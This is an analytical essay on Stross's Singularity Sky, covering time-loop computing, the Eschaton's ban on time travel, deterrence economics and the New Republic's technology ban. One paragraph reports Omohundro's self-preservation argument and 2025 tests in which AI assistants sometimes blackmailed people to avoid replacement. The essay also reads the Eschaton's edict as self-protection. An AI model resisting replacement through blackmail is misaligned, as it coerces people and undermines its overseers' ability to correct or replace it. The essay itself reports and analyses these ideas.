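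Other theories of time travel lead to weaker computers. One uses quantum teleportation and in effect discards every history that contradicts itself. With loops of limited size, such a computer could solve a class of problems that lies inside PSPACE and is probably smaller. Baumeler's *Causal loops* studies loops that must have exactly one consistent outcome. The program for 91 breaks that rule, since 7 and 13 both work. A program that accepts only the complete list of prime factors in increasing order obeys it, because every number has exactly one such list. Loops of this kind could factor enormous numbers but probably could not solve NP-complete problems.

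Computing with time loops does not necessarily produce a godlike mind. But Moravec pointed out that NP problems include finding the best arrangement of logic gates and the fastest program for a given task, so a machine that solved them could design better machines. This is the intelligence explosion again, with time loops used to design the machines. Stross had already connected hard problems with dangerous AI in his short story "Antibodies", which Baen has online. Its narrator hears that somebody has proved NP-complete problems are easy to solve, and thinks that mathematicians' ideas may be more dangerous than politicians'.

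A loop computer needs an exact question. Moravec suggested that it might even write poetry by searching for the best sequence of words, but someone would first have to write a test for good poems. Solving PSPACE problems would make the Eschaton unbeatable at games, codebreaking and much of engineering. It would not supply goals, or facts about the world that the Eschaton had never collected. To get such facts, the Eschaton also uses its loops to send information back in time to itself.

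### Why the Eschaton forbids it

The Eschaton is vulnerable to attacks on its own past, unlike an ordinary machine, whose past nobody can reach. A time traveller could prevent the Singularity, and Kara.Reviews' *Singularity Sky* gives this danger as the reason for the ban.

The edict's wording is consistent with self-protection. In it, the Eschaton says that it is descended from humans and exists in their future, which gives it reason to worry about what they do to history. The rule also covers only the Eschaton's own historic light cone. A guardian concerned mainly with human safety would be unlikely to limit the rule this way, and would also have had reason to forbid war, slavery and weapons that can sterilise a planet, none of which the edict mentions.

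The Eschaton's message places it in its readers' future, which is odd because they read the message after the Eschaton has appeared. One explanation is that a mind that computes with time loops depends on its later self for answers. Events centuries after the Singularity could then damage it as surely as earlier ones. This would explain why it cares so much about a fleet manoeuvre in *Singularity Sky*, long after its birth.

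Forbidding time travel also prevents competition, because a rival could arise the same way the Eschaton did. Anyone who can send information into the past can build a loop computer, and Aaronson and Watrous showed that all loop computers of limited size can solve the same class of problems.

The Eschaton breaks its own rule. Publishers Weekly's review of *Singularity Sky* says it can travel in time, and Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2018) notes that its wormholes crossed time as well as space. The wormholes are the weaker example, because no ordinary signal from the settlers could reach Earth before they had left. Its use of time loops for computing is a clear violation. This would be hypocritical if the rule were meant to keep causality intact, but it makes sense if the rule is meant to keep the Eschaton in existence.

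An AI could protect itself in this way without fearing death. In "The Basic AI Drives" (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that an AI with almost any goal would have a reason to protect itself, because it cannot pursue the goal once it is destroyed. Even a robot built only to play chess would resist being switched off, because it cannot win games while it is off. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, AI models from several companies acted as office assistants in fictional firms and sometimes used blackmail to avoid being replaced. The scenarios left the models few other options, so the results do not show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

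If Omohundro is right, people in the novels can learn very little about the Eschaton's goals from its edict, because it would need the same rule whatever it wanted. They can learn more from its treatment of the colonists. Fourmilab compares its remorse over the people it kills to a baker's over yeast, but it apparently wants people to exist. If it cared only about survival, killing everyone would have been safer than sending nine billion people to places where they might one day build time machines.

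### How does it remember a threat it has removed?

Elze Hamilton (2005) reported a book group's long argument about time travel in *Iron Sunrise*. The readers asked how the Eschaton could know to change the past to remove a threat if the change means the threat never happens. Several concluded that it does not really know the future and has blind spots.

The answer depends on the kind of time travel in the novels. The essay *Causal Universes* contrasts two kinds. In the Harry Potter books, a device called a Time-Turner sends people back a few hours but cannot change history, because whatever they do in the past has already happened. In the other kind, history can change, and the essay imagines a computer simulating such a universe and saving a copy of it every nanosecond. When somebody travels back, the computer could load the copy from that moment, add the traveller and continue from there.

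If history is fixed, the edict is pointless, at least as protection for the Eschaton's past. Moravec thought some odd accident would always stop a time traveller from preventing his own birth, and a similar accident would stop an assassin sent to prevent the Singularity.

Deutsch's probabilities give the Eschaton more reason to worry. Suppose a colonist is certain to go back and stop it from emerging. Without the Eschaton there would be no colonies and no colonist to stop it, so it would emerge after all. This loop has the same structure as the inverter, so the Eschaton exists with probability one half.

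The readers' puzzle has the same form. Suppose the Eschaton sends itself a warning only after an attack has happened. If a warning arrives, the Eschaton stops the attack and sends nothing. If none arrives, the attack happens and the Eschaton sends one. The warning therefore arrives half the time. The Eschaton would do better to send the warning whether or not it received one, because the only consistent history would then be one in which the warning arrives. But this method fails against an attack that destroys the Eschaton before it can send anything, because a history with no warning is then also consistent.

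If history can be overwritten, the puzzle is easier. The Eschaton sends a message back, history restarts from the date it arrives, and the new version of the Eschaton, which has no memory of the threat, reads a message from a future that will no longer happen. The Eschaton is also in the greatest danger in this case, since a successful attack would overwrite every trace of it, so it has to strike before anyone uses the time machine.

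One of Hamilton's readers preferred branching timelines, in which a change to the past starts a new branch and leaves the old one unchanged. On this view, the Eschaton tries to make every branch lead to the same result. Another reader remembered the phrase "in this timeline" from the book, which seemed to support branching, though it would fit an overwritten history just as well. Branching removes the paradox, but it also removes much of the Eschaton's motive for the edict. An assassin would create a new branch without an Eschaton, and the Eschaton that issued the edict would continue to exist in its own branch.

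Overwriting fits the novels best, because the Eschaton can lose everything and can still learn of dangers that no longer exist. The Eschaton's computers would also work this way. If the machine for 91 receives 20, it sends back 21, and history restarts with 21 in place of 20. The number rises with each restart until it passes 90, then wraps around and climbs to 7, which comes back unchanged, so history moves on. People in the surviving history see only the 7. With 97 the restarts would never end, unless the program also counted its attempts and gave up. A careless amateur could trap the whole universe in a loop without anyone noticing, which would be another reason to forbid others to use one.

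## How does the Eschaton enforce its rule?

Most people in the novels encounter only the Eschaton's mildest method, the warning on the monument. Every colony has a copy, so no government can claim not to know the rule. The Eschaton uses harsher methods on governments that ignore the warning. It sends human agents to sabotage forbidden projects, throws asteroids at planets, and makes stars explode.

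### From sabotage to supernovae

The agents are ordinary people who take instructions from Herman. They can pass on information or quietly damage a machine without anyone suspecting the Eschaton's involvement. Martin Springfield, the starship engineer in *Singularity Sky*, is the agent readers see at work.

The next step up is to hit a planet. Fourmilab calls the missiles relativistic, which means they travel at a good fraction of the speed of light. A 2008 review signed "Markus" has asteroids at 500 miles per second, only about 0.3 per cent of light speed. Even at that speed, a rock one kilometre across would hit with about 1.6 times the energy of the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, which was roughly 10 kilometres across and probably arrived at about 20 kilometres per second. The smaller rock would have a thousandth of the mass but move forty times as fast, and energy grows with the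 square of speed.

The harshest method is an artificial supernova, which kills everyone in the star's own system and floods neighbouring systems with radiation. According to Fourmilab, the Eschaton does this when the forbidden work threatens to spread. In a Goodreads review, Peter Tillman quotes Rachel Mansour, the United Nations agent, as saying that if the Eschaton blew up the New Republic's sun, people would have to evacuate 50 star systems. Evacuation is possible because starships can outrun the radiation, which travels no faster than light. A colony 20 light-years away would have 20 years to leave, if it had enough ships and somewhere to go.

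The Eschaton has to strike before anyone uses a time machine, so its punishments also serve as prevention. They destroy the machine and the people who know how to build another. Paul Lucas writes in Strange Horizons that the Eschaton obliterated any civilisation that even experimented with travel into the past.

### The admirals' plan

The main case in *Singularity Sky* starts when the Festival reaches Rochard's World. A naval detachment challenges it and is lost. The news reaches New Prague, the New Republic's capital, 40 light-years away, sooner than a radio message could. The Admiralty assembles a battle fleet led by the *Lord Vanek*. The fleet is to jump about four thousand years into the future and then come back, arriving at Rochard's World much earlier than a direct voyage would allow.

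Accounts of the novel differ on how early the admirals plan to arrive. According to TV Tropes, a fan-written wiki, they want to arrive just after the colony sent its call for help, so that rescue seems immediate to the people calling. A 2010 blog review, *Singularity Sky by Charles Stross*, describes them as trying to arrive before the Festival and prevent the revolution. M. A. Orthofer (2017), at the Complete Review, writes that they plan to undo the Festival altogether.

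The first version is much easier to defend under the Eschaton's rule. Suppose the Festival arrives on day 0, the news reaches New Prague the same day, and the fleet sails on day 60. If the fleet reaches Rochard's World on day 1, it arrives 59 days before it left by the calendar at home. But the Festival is already there and the call has already gone out, so the fleet cannot remove the reason for its own voyage. Light from the battle will not reach New Prague for another 40 years, so the departure goes ahead undisturbed as long as nobody aboard uses a faster-than-light channel to report home before day 60.

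If the fleet arrives on day −1, it can destroy the Festival before the first telephone falls. Nobody then calls for help, so the Admiralty has no reason to send it.

The fleet's route is harder to defend than its arrival date. To return from four thousand years ahead, the ships have to enter their own past, where their actions at Rochard's World could affect the future they just left. One Goodreads reader, Lee, recalls that the fleet could also collect messages in the future about the battle it had yet to fight. If the fleet learned that it had lost, a sensible admiral would turn back and the defeat would never happen, which is a version of the grandfather paradox.

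The best defence of the plan is Markus's distinction between local and global violations of causality. He says the fleet's manoeuvre is a local violation and that the Eschaton reacts harshly only to global ones. He does not define the terms, but a natural reading is that a local loop affects only a small region for a short time, while a global one changes history that others depend on. Orthofer quotes the commandment with the word "globally", which most other reviewers leave out. On that wording, an admiral could argue that gaining a few weeks at one remote colony would not concern the Eschaton. Orthofer himself thinks the fleet would probably have to break the rule to succeed.

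### Two agents on one ship

Rachel is in New Prague under deep cover when the preparations begin. She is less worried about the Festival than about the admirals provoking the Eschaton. She recruits Martin, whom the Admiralty has hired to upgrade its drives, to watch for signs of a time loop. Martin already works for Herman, who wants him to sabotage the plan.

She later drops her cover and joins the flagship as a diplomatic observer. Fourmilab traces her authority to the terms on which the New Republic acquired its advanced technology from Earth. Those terms let an inspector check that nobody uses the technology in a way that would provoke the Eschaton to act against the New Republic or Earth. She can observe, argue and report, but cannot order the fleet to turn around.

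Martin's instructions are to spoil the manoeuvre just enough to make it look unworkable, rather than to wreck the engines. Publishers Weekly says that he and Rachel work for different masters but that both must either defuse the crisis or sabotage the fleet. Little, Brown, the British publisher, describes their orders similarly but wrongly says the fleet sets out from Earth.

Martin plants an error of 16 microseconds in the drive code. A single delay that short would make no difference to a battle fleet, so the error must grow somehow, perhaps by repeating. A clock that is off by 16 microseconds every second drifts by about 23 days over four thousand years. A delay that long would ruin this plan, because the Festival needs only days to overturn society on Rochard's World.

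The fleet sets out, fires on another state's civilian ships by mistake, jumps far forward in time, and reaches Rochard's World slightly late. Vassily Muller, a young secret policeman, has Martin arrested as a spy, but the error is already in the code, so the arrest comes too late to save the plan. The court-martial is a fake, staged to make Rachel give herself away. She does, but she also incapacitates everyone in the courtroom and escapes with Martin in a lifeboat. The Festival's defences then destroy the fleet.

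They might well have done so even if it had arrived on time, so the sabotage probably made little difference to the battle. It mattered because it kept the admirals from gaining anything from their time loop, and no supernova followed. The fleet had still travelled thousands of years into the future and back, which suggests that the Eschaton tolerates more than a strict reading of its commandment would allow.

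### When does the threat work?

In a simple economic model of deterrence, a threat deters a state if the chance of punishment, multiplied by the loss, is greater than what the state hopes to gain. Suppose the New Republic values a successful time loop at 10 and its own survival at 1,000. The threat then deters its leaders only if they believe the risk of punishment is above 1 per cent. If they believe it is 5 per cent, they expect to lose 50 for a gain of 10, so they keep their fleet at home. They send it if they believe the risk is 0.5 per cent, because the expected loss is then only 5.

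Leaders act on the risk they believe they face, and they can reach very different estimates from the same facts. The admirals might see a one in ten chance that their plan breaks the rule, a one in two chance that the Eschaton notices, and a one in ten chance that it then acts, which gives a combined risk of 0.5 per cent. Rachel might put the same three chances at one in two, one in two and one in five, which gives 5 per cent. The fleet can be sent without either side being stupid or suicidal, because they disagree about what breaks the rule and about how a mind that nobody understands tends to behave.

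Harsher punishment does little to deter people who already expect to lose everything. Also, if the Eschaton destroys planets for mere experiments, a government that has begun experimenting gains nothing by stopping, unless it can hide what it has done. Its best hope may be to finish its time machine quickly and use it against the Eschaton. Ordinary criminal law avoids this problem by punishing murder more severely than robbery, so that a robber still has a reason not to kill.

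For the Eschaton's threats to work, states that obey also have to be safe. The punishments in the reviewers' accounts all concern time travel, so "ruthless" seems a better word for the Eschaton than "capricious", which Kara.Reviews uses. If it were literally capricious, its threats would be almost useless. Suppose a state thinks it has a 5 per cent chance of destruction if it breaks the rule and a 4.5 per cent chance if it obeys. Breaking the rule then adds only half a percentage point of risk, which puts the state in the same position as the admirals who sail.

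### Punishing the neighbours

A supernova's effects cross political borders. Corinna Underwood (2004), reviewing the novel for Curled Up With a Good Book, notes that the admirals' plan endangers all of the New Republic's colonies. The 50 star systems Rachel mentions would include people who never had a say in the New Republic's affairs.

This gives the neighbours a strong reason to keep watch, and they may have reason to step in even when the risk is too small to deter the offender. Suppose each of the 50 systems would lose 200 if it had to evacuate, and each accepts the admirals' low estimate of the risk, 0.5 per cent. Each then expects to lose 1, and together they expect to lose 50. The New Republic expects a net gain of 5, which is the 10 it hopes to gain minus an expected loss of 5. The neighbours could pay it 6 to abandon the plan, or 0.12 each, and everybody would be better off. They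 could also spend the money on inspectors.

Each neighbour would rather leave the policing to the others, which is a reason to have a common body do it. In the novels this body is the United Nations, though the Eschaton never appointed it. The 2010 review attributes the UN's policing to enlightened self-interest, because it fears getting caught in somebody else's punishment. In a passage that Kara.Reviews quotes, Martin says the UN also acts as insurer of last resort for major disasters. It would therefore have to pay if 50 star systems were ruined, which gives it a strong reason to look for violations.

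Earth may also fear that the Eschaton will hold it responsible, because it sold the New Republic its technology. This would explain why the terms of sale provide for inspectors. Fear of the blast cannot be Earth's only motive. Another Goodreads reviewer, Olethros, puts the New Republic 250 light-years from Earth. Astronomers usually put the danger zone of a supernova at tens of light-years, and the light would take 250 years to arrive anyway.

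The United Nations is a weak police force, though. Martin says in the same passage that it has no foreign policy and that its Security Council is very hard to bring to agreement. According to TV Tropes, it has scores of agents who enforce the Eschaton's laws, and backward worlds respect it because they associate it with the half-mythical Earth their ancestors came from. Rachel gets onto the flagship because of that respect, but the admirals still don't listen to her.

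Human rulers have also used collective punishment. In medieval England, a system called frankpledge put men into groups of about ten. If a member was accused of a crime and his group failed to produce him, the whole group paid a fine. This gave the king some policing without the cost of a police force. The Fourth Geneva Convention of 1949, by contrast, forbids an occupying power to punish people for offences they did not personally commit. By that standard, the Eschaton's supernovae are unjust. Most people on Rochard's World may not own a telephone or vote on naval strategy, and a child on a neighbouring planet has less influence still. The Eschaton could answer that one unpunished time machine might erase everyone, including that child. That is a reason to stop the machine, but it justifies killing bystanders only if nothing gentler would work.

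Collective punishment also has practical drawbacks for the Eschaton. A reckless state could blackmail its neighbours by threatening to build a time machine unless they paid it. People who may die for a neighbour's crime also have less reason to obey, because obeying does not guarantee their safety. The extra deaths add very little deterrence unless the neighbours can find out what a suspect is doing and stop it.

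### "Or else"

The commandment does not name a penalty, so a state cannot look up the punishment for a violation and decide to accept it. The Eschaton can also respond to a small offence with sabotage without seeming to go back on its word. By the time of *Singularity Sky*, people can largely guess the penalty because they know what happened to earlier offenders.

The boundary of the Eschaton's rule is unclear, so a cautious government stays well away from it. If the Eschaton had banned only arrivals before the event that prompted the trip, the admirals in *Singularity Sky* could have aimed for one minute after it. Suppose a bold plan gains 10 with a believed 0.9 per cent risk of losing 1,000, while a milder plan gains 6 with a 0.1 per cent risk of the same loss. The bold plan is worth 10 − 9 = 1 and the mild one 6 − 1 = 5. A government that reasons this way chooses the mild plan, although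 it would have accepted either risk if the only alternative were staying at home.

But vagueness has this effect only on people who believe that the risk rises as they approach the line. The New Republic's officers treat doubt about the line as permission. They also think an enemy has invaded their territory, which puts them under pressure to act and makes the gain look larger. If they valued the gain at 60 instead of 10, even a 5 per cent risk would no longer deter them.

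The Eschaton may have had little choice but to word its law vaguely. A precise law would have to describe which loops are harmless and which are dangerous, so the stone inscriptions would teach thousands of colonies the basics of time travel. It would also encourage people to build machines that were only just legal, which a later government could easily adapt. With a vague law, however, the Eschaton has to deal with borderline cases one at a time.

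### Why sabotage comes first

Martin's sabotage suits a borderline case well. If the Eschaton has misjudged the admirals, at worst a fleet arrives late, whereas a supernova is irreversible. Sabotage also spares the colonists, whom the Eschaton put effort into settling.

Sabotage can also deter by making a time loop look useless, which strategists call deterrence by denial, as distinct from deterrence by punishment. In the model, denial reduces the expected gain. If the admirals come to think that a time loop has only one chance in ten of working, a prize of 10 is worth only 1 to them. The expected loss from their 0.5 per cent risk of punishment is still 5, so they now stay at home, although they fear the Eschaton no more than before. This is why Martin has to make the plan seem unworkable instead of blowing up the engines. An explosion would send the Admiralty looking for a culprit, but a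 disappointing result might persuade it to give up the idea.

Secret sabotage, however, adds nothing to the Eschaton's reputation. A navy that thinks its clocks were wrong may build better ones and try again, and other governments learn nothing. The Eschaton therefore needs a few widely known punishments to keep its warning believable, and can use sabotage in other cases.

Sabotage also requires an agent to be in place before the attempt. Herman had recruited Martin long before the fleet sailed, and the New Republic gave him access to its engines because it relied on Earth for advanced technology. A state with good engineers of its own would have had no reason to hire him.

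## How does the New Republic's ban on technology differ from the Eschaton's ban?

The New Republic must obey the Eschaton's law, but it also enforces a much wider ban of its own. Most of its subjects may not own a telephone, let alone a cornucopia machine. Both bans deny others a powerful technology and protect whoever issued them. The Eschaton's ban has held since the Singularity, while the New Republic's fails on Rochard's World within days.

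### Why the settlers gave up their machines

Most of the New Republic's first settlers came from Eastern Europe, and many remembered the years after communism fell there in 1989, when factories closed and inflation eroded people's savings. The Eschaton gave them cornucopia machines, as it did the other colonists. The machines could have kept everyone fed and clothed, but they would also have made most jobs pointless, and people who had lived through one economic collapse had reason to fear another. The winners of a later civil war destroyed the last cornucopia machine and set up a feudal order that promised everyone a place in society. They held most technology at the level of late nineteenth-century Europe, and the society took on Victorian manners.

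Rationing the machines would have been hard. A machine that copies itself once a day becomes more than a million machines in 20 days, so even one in the wrong hands could have ended the policy.

The rulers kept some advanced technology for themselves. Fourmilab notes that they import special starship technology and faster-than-light communications from Earth, and reserve them for running their small empire and putting down revolts. Paul Lucas, in Strange Horizons, compares them to real autocrats who stay in power by controlling everyday necessities. On this view, the ban may have begun as protection against unemployment, but by the time of the novel it mainly keeps people dependent on the state.

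The Curator's Office, the secret police, enforces the ban. One of its trainees, Vassily Muller, has Martin arrested aboard the flagship. Vassily is the son of the revolutionary Burya Rubenstein and has worked hard to live that down. A senior man from the office also poses as the fleet commander's attendant. The police worry as much about ideas from abroad as about machines. William Stoddard, in Black Gate, quotes them calling the view, common on Earth, that tax is no different from extortion "nonsense verging on sedition".

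The Libertarian Futurist Society (2004) describes Rochard's World, the New Republic's youngest colony, as a convenient place to exile people in trouble with the police. The Festival's telephones therefore land on a planet where the state has been sending its opponents.

### What people wished for

The Festival travels between stars in starwisps, tiny probes that carry its members as data. When it arrives, it takes apart small bodies at the edge of the planetary system and builds whatever it needs from the material. Its original job was to repair information networks across the galaxy. It prefers to deal with other uploaded civilisations, but it will trade with anyone who has something new to tell it. People on Rochard's World who pick up a telephone hear a voice ask, "Will you entertain us?"

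Rubenstein trades the Festival an essay on what a sudden singularity would do to a repressive regime, and receives a cornucopia machine in return. He calls his politics Marxism-Gilderism, after Karl Marx and George Gilder, an American champion of free markets and new technology. Under its slogan, each person contributes according to his imagination instead of his ability. His followers use the Festival's machines to make advanced weapons within days, and the colonial government cannot hold them off.

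Rubenstein's victory does him little good. A revolutionary movement offers people things they cannot get from the existing state, and now they can get almost anything from a machine. In the novel's words, they "rapidly learned that they didn't need a government", which applies to his revolutionary councils as much as to the governor. His own followers have also become as rigid as the officials they fought. Sister Stratagems the Seventh tells him that he is relying on old revolutionary traditions in the middle of a singularity. She is one of the Critics, who travel with the Festival and pay for their passage with commentary on the societies they visit. Stross made the same point in the WELL discussion that Lebkowsky introduced, saying that even the radicals want to hold a revolution "the way great-grandpappy ran one".

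The governor, Duke Felix Politkovsky, also makes a wish while his palace is under fire, asking to be a boy again with three loyal animal companions and exciting adventures. He gets all of it, but the adventures are dangerous, and he spends them fleeing from the Mimes, other companions of the Festival who turn the people they meet into half-mechanical zombies. Rubenstein's party eventually finds him mummified on a hillside, still able to communicate through Rubenstein's new brain implant. He asks to leave with the Festival.

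### A fleet built for the wrong war

Stross wrote in his 2013 blog post about the novel that he had been reading too much David Weber, an American author of military space opera, and had noticed that the navies in such books often met their equals. He wondered what would happen if a Napoleonic fleet ran into a nuclear submarine, or even an unarmed modern icebreaker. He chose as his model what he called "the most barkingly insane naval expedition of recent history".

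In 1904 Russia was losing a war with Japan, which had besieged the Russian base at Port Arthur in China. The tsar's government sent its Baltic Fleet about 18,000 miles to relieve it. Many of the sailors were raw recruits, and many of the ships were so new that their crews were still finding faults. In the North Sea the Russians fired on British fishing boats, mistaking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Port Arthur surrendered in January 1905, while the fleet was on its way. The fleet kept going, and in May the Japanese destroyed most of it at Tsushima.

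The New Republic's fleet repeats much of this voyage, including the attack on civilians. Its commander, Admiral Kurtz, is an aged war hero who has had two strokes and believes he is pregnant with an elephant. Stross had written much of the campaign before he realised that the fleet had no enemy. In an Edinburgh pub in August 1997, he asked for a threat that the navy could not understand, and a friend suggested the Festival Fringe, the city's annual August arts festival. The New Republic therefore prepares for battle against a kind of carnival, the Festival. It knows so little about its opponent that the few extra weeks it planned to gain through a time loop would not have helped it understand the Festival.

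The Festival's defenders, automated ships called Bouncers, release self-replicating robots that eat the New Republic's ships. The fleet destroys one Bouncer. Lucas thinks Stross makes the robots too powerful. Machines that small resemble microbes, he argues, so a fleet that expected them could electrify its hulls, hit them with lasers and magnetic fields, or release robots of its own. The objection is fair about the physics, but the New Republic's rulers rejected the technology they now have to fight, and a navy that has never built such robots is poorly prepared to defend itself against them. Captain Mirsky had tried to warn the Admiralty about self-replicating weapons, and he believes this is why he was not promoted to admiral.

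### Stross on Leo Strauss

Stross told the WELL forum that the novel is a critique of conservatism. He meant a doctrine that denies people equal worth and equality before the law, not the everyday conservatism that values self-reliance and leaving the neighbours alone. He named the political philosopher Leo Strauss (1899–1973) as its most recent proponent. In his account, the doctrine divides people into three ranks. Enlightened philosophers lead, "gentlemen" trained as patriots and warriors defend the hierarchy, and the majority exist to be led. Its adherents regard a liberal democracy as decadent because its comforts remove the urge to strive for glory. He added that such a society does not need a king, though its logic leads to one.

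The New Republic fits this description closely. It has an aristocracy, an officer class ready to fight at short notice, and a population the state keeps ignorant. Strauss admired Plato, and Stross wondered whether the name New Republic was an ironic echo of Plato's *Republic*, though he had not been consciously aware of the details when he chose the name. He invented the Festival as the opposite of this society, with a limitless appetite for the kind of communication the New Republic suppresses.

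Strauss's admirers would dispute this portrayal. Catherine and Michael Zuckert, in *The Truth about Leo Strauss* (2006), argue that he was a friend of liberal democracy who criticised it in order to strengthen it. The novel does not depend on who is right, because it never mentions Strauss and its satire would work as well against any hereditary elite. But Stross's explanation leaves out the settlers' own reason for the ban. They had watched an economy collapse, and a promise that everyone would have a place could appeal to people who did not want to be ruled by philosophers or gentlemen.

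### One forbidden act and a thousand forbidden things

The Eschaton forbids time travel but lets people own machines capable of it. Any faster-than-light starship might serve as a time machine, yet ships fly between the colonies every day, and the Eschaton punishes only their misuse. The New Republic forbids the technology itself and must also forbid knowledge of it. Stross told the WELL forum that without access to tools and ideas, "you can be kept as a serf down on the farm" and never learn that anything better is possible. The Eschaton can therefore carve its law on a monument on every colony, whereas the New Republic would undermine its ban if it told people everything they were missing.

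The Eschaton and the New Republic's government both exempt themselves from their own bans. The Eschaton computes with time loops, and the New Republic's officials use starships and faster-than-light messages. The Eschaton built the technology it uses, but the New Republic buys its best equipment abroad and has to let foreign engineers and inspectors aboard its ships.

The Eschaton acts in its own interest, but its rule also benefits everyone else, because a time traveller who erased the Eschaton could erase the colonies as well. The New Republic's ban also benefits its subjects if they value a secure place in society more than medicine, travel or a choice of work. But they cannot easily make that comparison, because the state hides what they are giving up. The colonists under the Eschaton, by contrast, know what it forbids and can see that they lose little by going without.

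An ordinary person could live a long life without the Eschaton's rule ever affecting them, whereas the New Republic's ban affects how people work, talk to their friends, fall ill and raise their children. However, the New Republic aims its punishments at the people who break its ban. It exiled Rubenstein for leading an uprising, while his neighbours stayed where they were. The Eschaton may kill a whole planet over a decision that only an admiral could have made. Someone who wanted to be left in peace would prefer the Eschaton's law, as long as nobody in power nearby planned to break it.

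The biggest practical difference is how many people want to break each ban. Almost everyone could use a cornucopia machine, but a time loop is useful mainly to governments, and few others can afford starships. Suppose the New Republic has 100 million subjects, each with a one in ten million chance per year of getting a cornucopia machine. Its police, the Curator's Office, would then face about ten machines a year, any of which could multiply into millions. Suppose also that 1,000 governments could build a time machine, each with a one in a thousand chance per year of trying. The Eschaton would then face about one attempt a year, and it can warn itself from the future, while the Curator's Office has to rely on informers and young agents like Vassily.

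The New Republic also controls only its own territory. Its ban worked as long as foreigners respected its borders, or at least smuggled in their machines one at a time, as Rachel planned to do. The Festival ignored the borders and gave the machines to everybody at once. In a third novel, which Stross abandoned, the disruption would have spread from Rochard's World to the whole New Republic within about ten years, leaving the navy's crews unpaid and ready to turn to piracy.

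A ban like the New Republic's would have suited the Eschaton well. A society limited to steam engines cannot build a time machine, and Herman would have had far less work if every colony had started with ploughs and no cornucopia machines. The Eschaton instead gave the colonists cornucopia machines, which could help them develop the technology it forbade. Either it valued their comfort enough to accept the extra risk, or it was so sure of catching offenders that the risk seemed small.

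### Class and gender under the ban

Markus Öhman examined how much the ban burdens women and the lower classes in his undergraduate thesis, *Gender, Class and Transhumanism in Charles Stross' Novel Singularity Sky* (2012). He found that only one woman from the New Republic has even a brief speaking part, and she is an armed revolutionary, so she is hardly typical. Birth also fixes a man's rank, and both Martin and Rachel lose patience with the aristocrats they deal with.

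Öhman also found hierarchies outside the New Republic's official order. Rubenstein's revolutionaries rank one another by their grasp of doctrine and their commitment to it. The Critics have better technology, but it has not made them equal. Their society is matriarchal, and they rank one another by knowledge. Sister Stratagems speaks in riddles partly because she hopes to sound wise enough to become queen one day, and the only male Critic in the book is rudely dismissed when he makes a single comment.

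While the Festival is in orbit, Rochard's World becomes what Öhman calls a "classless anarchistic non-society". He argues that the upheaval gives women more freedom, but concedes that he is inferring this, because Stross does not show it. The inference is plausible for Plotsk, the northern city where Rubenstein and others settle afterwards, but much weaker for Novy Petrograd, where the surviving senior officers restore imperial authority and people return to their old lives.

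In the thesis, Öhman also criticizes how Stross portrays women who gain knowledge. The fugitive duke describes village women so wise that their wisdom leaks out and brings the objects around them to life. Sister Stratagems travels in a walking hut like that of Baba Yaga, the witch in Russian folklore. Öhman objects that people have long used the idea of witchcraft to make learned women look dangerous. However, the story is full of Russian folklore, and people brought up on such tales might well wish for things like these. Öhman has no such complaint about Rachel. At the fake court-martial she seems about to give herself up for the man she loves, as heroines often do, but she rescues him by force instead, as a male action hero would.

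### Rachel's case against censorship

During their escape from the flagship, Rachel and Martin pick up Vassily, who was sucked into space while trying to break into their lifeboat. He is furious when the fleet is destroyed, and Rachel explains what went wrong. People from Earth had spent forty years telling the New Republic's leaders that "information wants to be free". The phrase, which the writer Stewart Brand coined in 1984, means that information is hard to contain. Copying it costs almost nothing, and whoever passes it on still has it, so a censor fails if even one copy gets through. Brand also edited the *Whole Earth Catalog*, whose successor, *Whole Earth Review*, Stross read for twenty years. The sign outside Martin and Rachel's shop in Plotsk, which offers "access to tools and ideas", comes from there.

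Rachel concedes that some knowledge is dangerous, but she tells Vassily that Earth once had to admit it could not stop such knowledge from spreading, and that trying to was "worse than the disease itself". Her people decided they could live more easily with a low background rate of terrible events, which Lucas identifies as terrorist attacks, than with total surveillance and censorship.

The argument depends on how bad the worst event can be. Suppose a free planet of a billion people suffers ten attacks a year and each kills 100. Each person's risk is one in a million per year, and most people would accept that to keep the police out of their homes. Now suppose the same freedom carries a one in a thousand chance per year that somebody releases a weapon that kills everyone. Each person's risk is then a thousand times higher, and nobody would survive to reconsider the policy.

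A successful time machine belongs with the second kind of danger, since it could erase the society that tolerated it. Rachel, whose job is disarmament, seems to accept this, so she disagrees with the New Republic about which things to forbid and how much control that requires. She would let people have telephones and cornucopia machines but would inspect starships.

But a cornucopia machine can make weapons as well as bread, so the line between the two is less clear than she suggests. On Rochard's World, Rubenstein's followers soon use theirs to arm themselves. If a stored pattern existed for a weapon that could sterilise a planet, anyone with a machine and enough raw material could make one. Earth has apparently avoided disaster, but it had time to adjust, and its private insurers had a strong interest in their customers' behaviour.

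### What abundance does to Rochard's World

The events on the planet also make Rachel's side look bad. Rubenstein travels through countryside where farms float inside spheres and dangerous robots multiply unchecked. Fourmilab describes "headlaunchers", which infect people, devour their bodies and shoot their brains into space so that the Festival can upload them. The Festival will give anyone the means to become almost anything without asking whether they have thought about it.

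Stoddard compares the cornucopia machine to a genie that grants people exactly what they wish for without protecting them from the consequences. It reminds him of the Grimms' tale "The Fisherman and His Wife", in which a magic fish gives a woman a cottage, a castle and a throne, then puts her back in her hovel when she asks to be like God.

Stross was similarly pessimistic on the WELL, where he said the machines brought "transient wealth" along with "a lot of headaches and atrocities". They did not fundamentally change how people thought, and most people eventually went back to what they knew because the new things were unreliable and could kill anyone who did not understand them. He did not accept the utopian idea that the right gadgets in the right hands would end the world's inequities. He thought access to tools and ideas was a good start, but freedom also required equality before the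 law and the right to hold unpopular opinions, which machines could not provide.

All this does not show that the founders were right, as a defender of the ban might argue, because the ban had made people less able to cope. They met these machines as adults with no experience of them, no schools that taught their use and no free press to spread warnings. The episode does count against ending such a ban overnight, and here Earth's policy was not obviously wiser than the Festival's. Rachel had brought a cornucopia machine to undermine the regime, and nothing suggests that she had also brought anyone to teach people how to use it. In 2010 the war scholar David Betz nevertheless used the rain of telephones as the model for a real proposal to give a phone to every Afghan.

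### An invasion without an enemy

Kara.Reviews' *Review of Singularity Sky* quotes the novel's opening sentence, which calls the morning the telephones fall "the day war was declared". But only the New Republic thinks it is at war. Rachel tells Vassily that the Festival has no opinion on anything and "just is". Martin calls what happened a sudden overdose of change and insists it was not an attack.

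Simon's Book Blog (2004) partly defends the officers' mistake. The Festival's arrival disrupts the state's power as thoroughly as an invasion would, so taking it for one is "not as strange a misconception as it sounds". The government loses control of the planet whether or not anyone meant to take it. Rachel and Martin concede that the Festival threatened the New Republic's existence.

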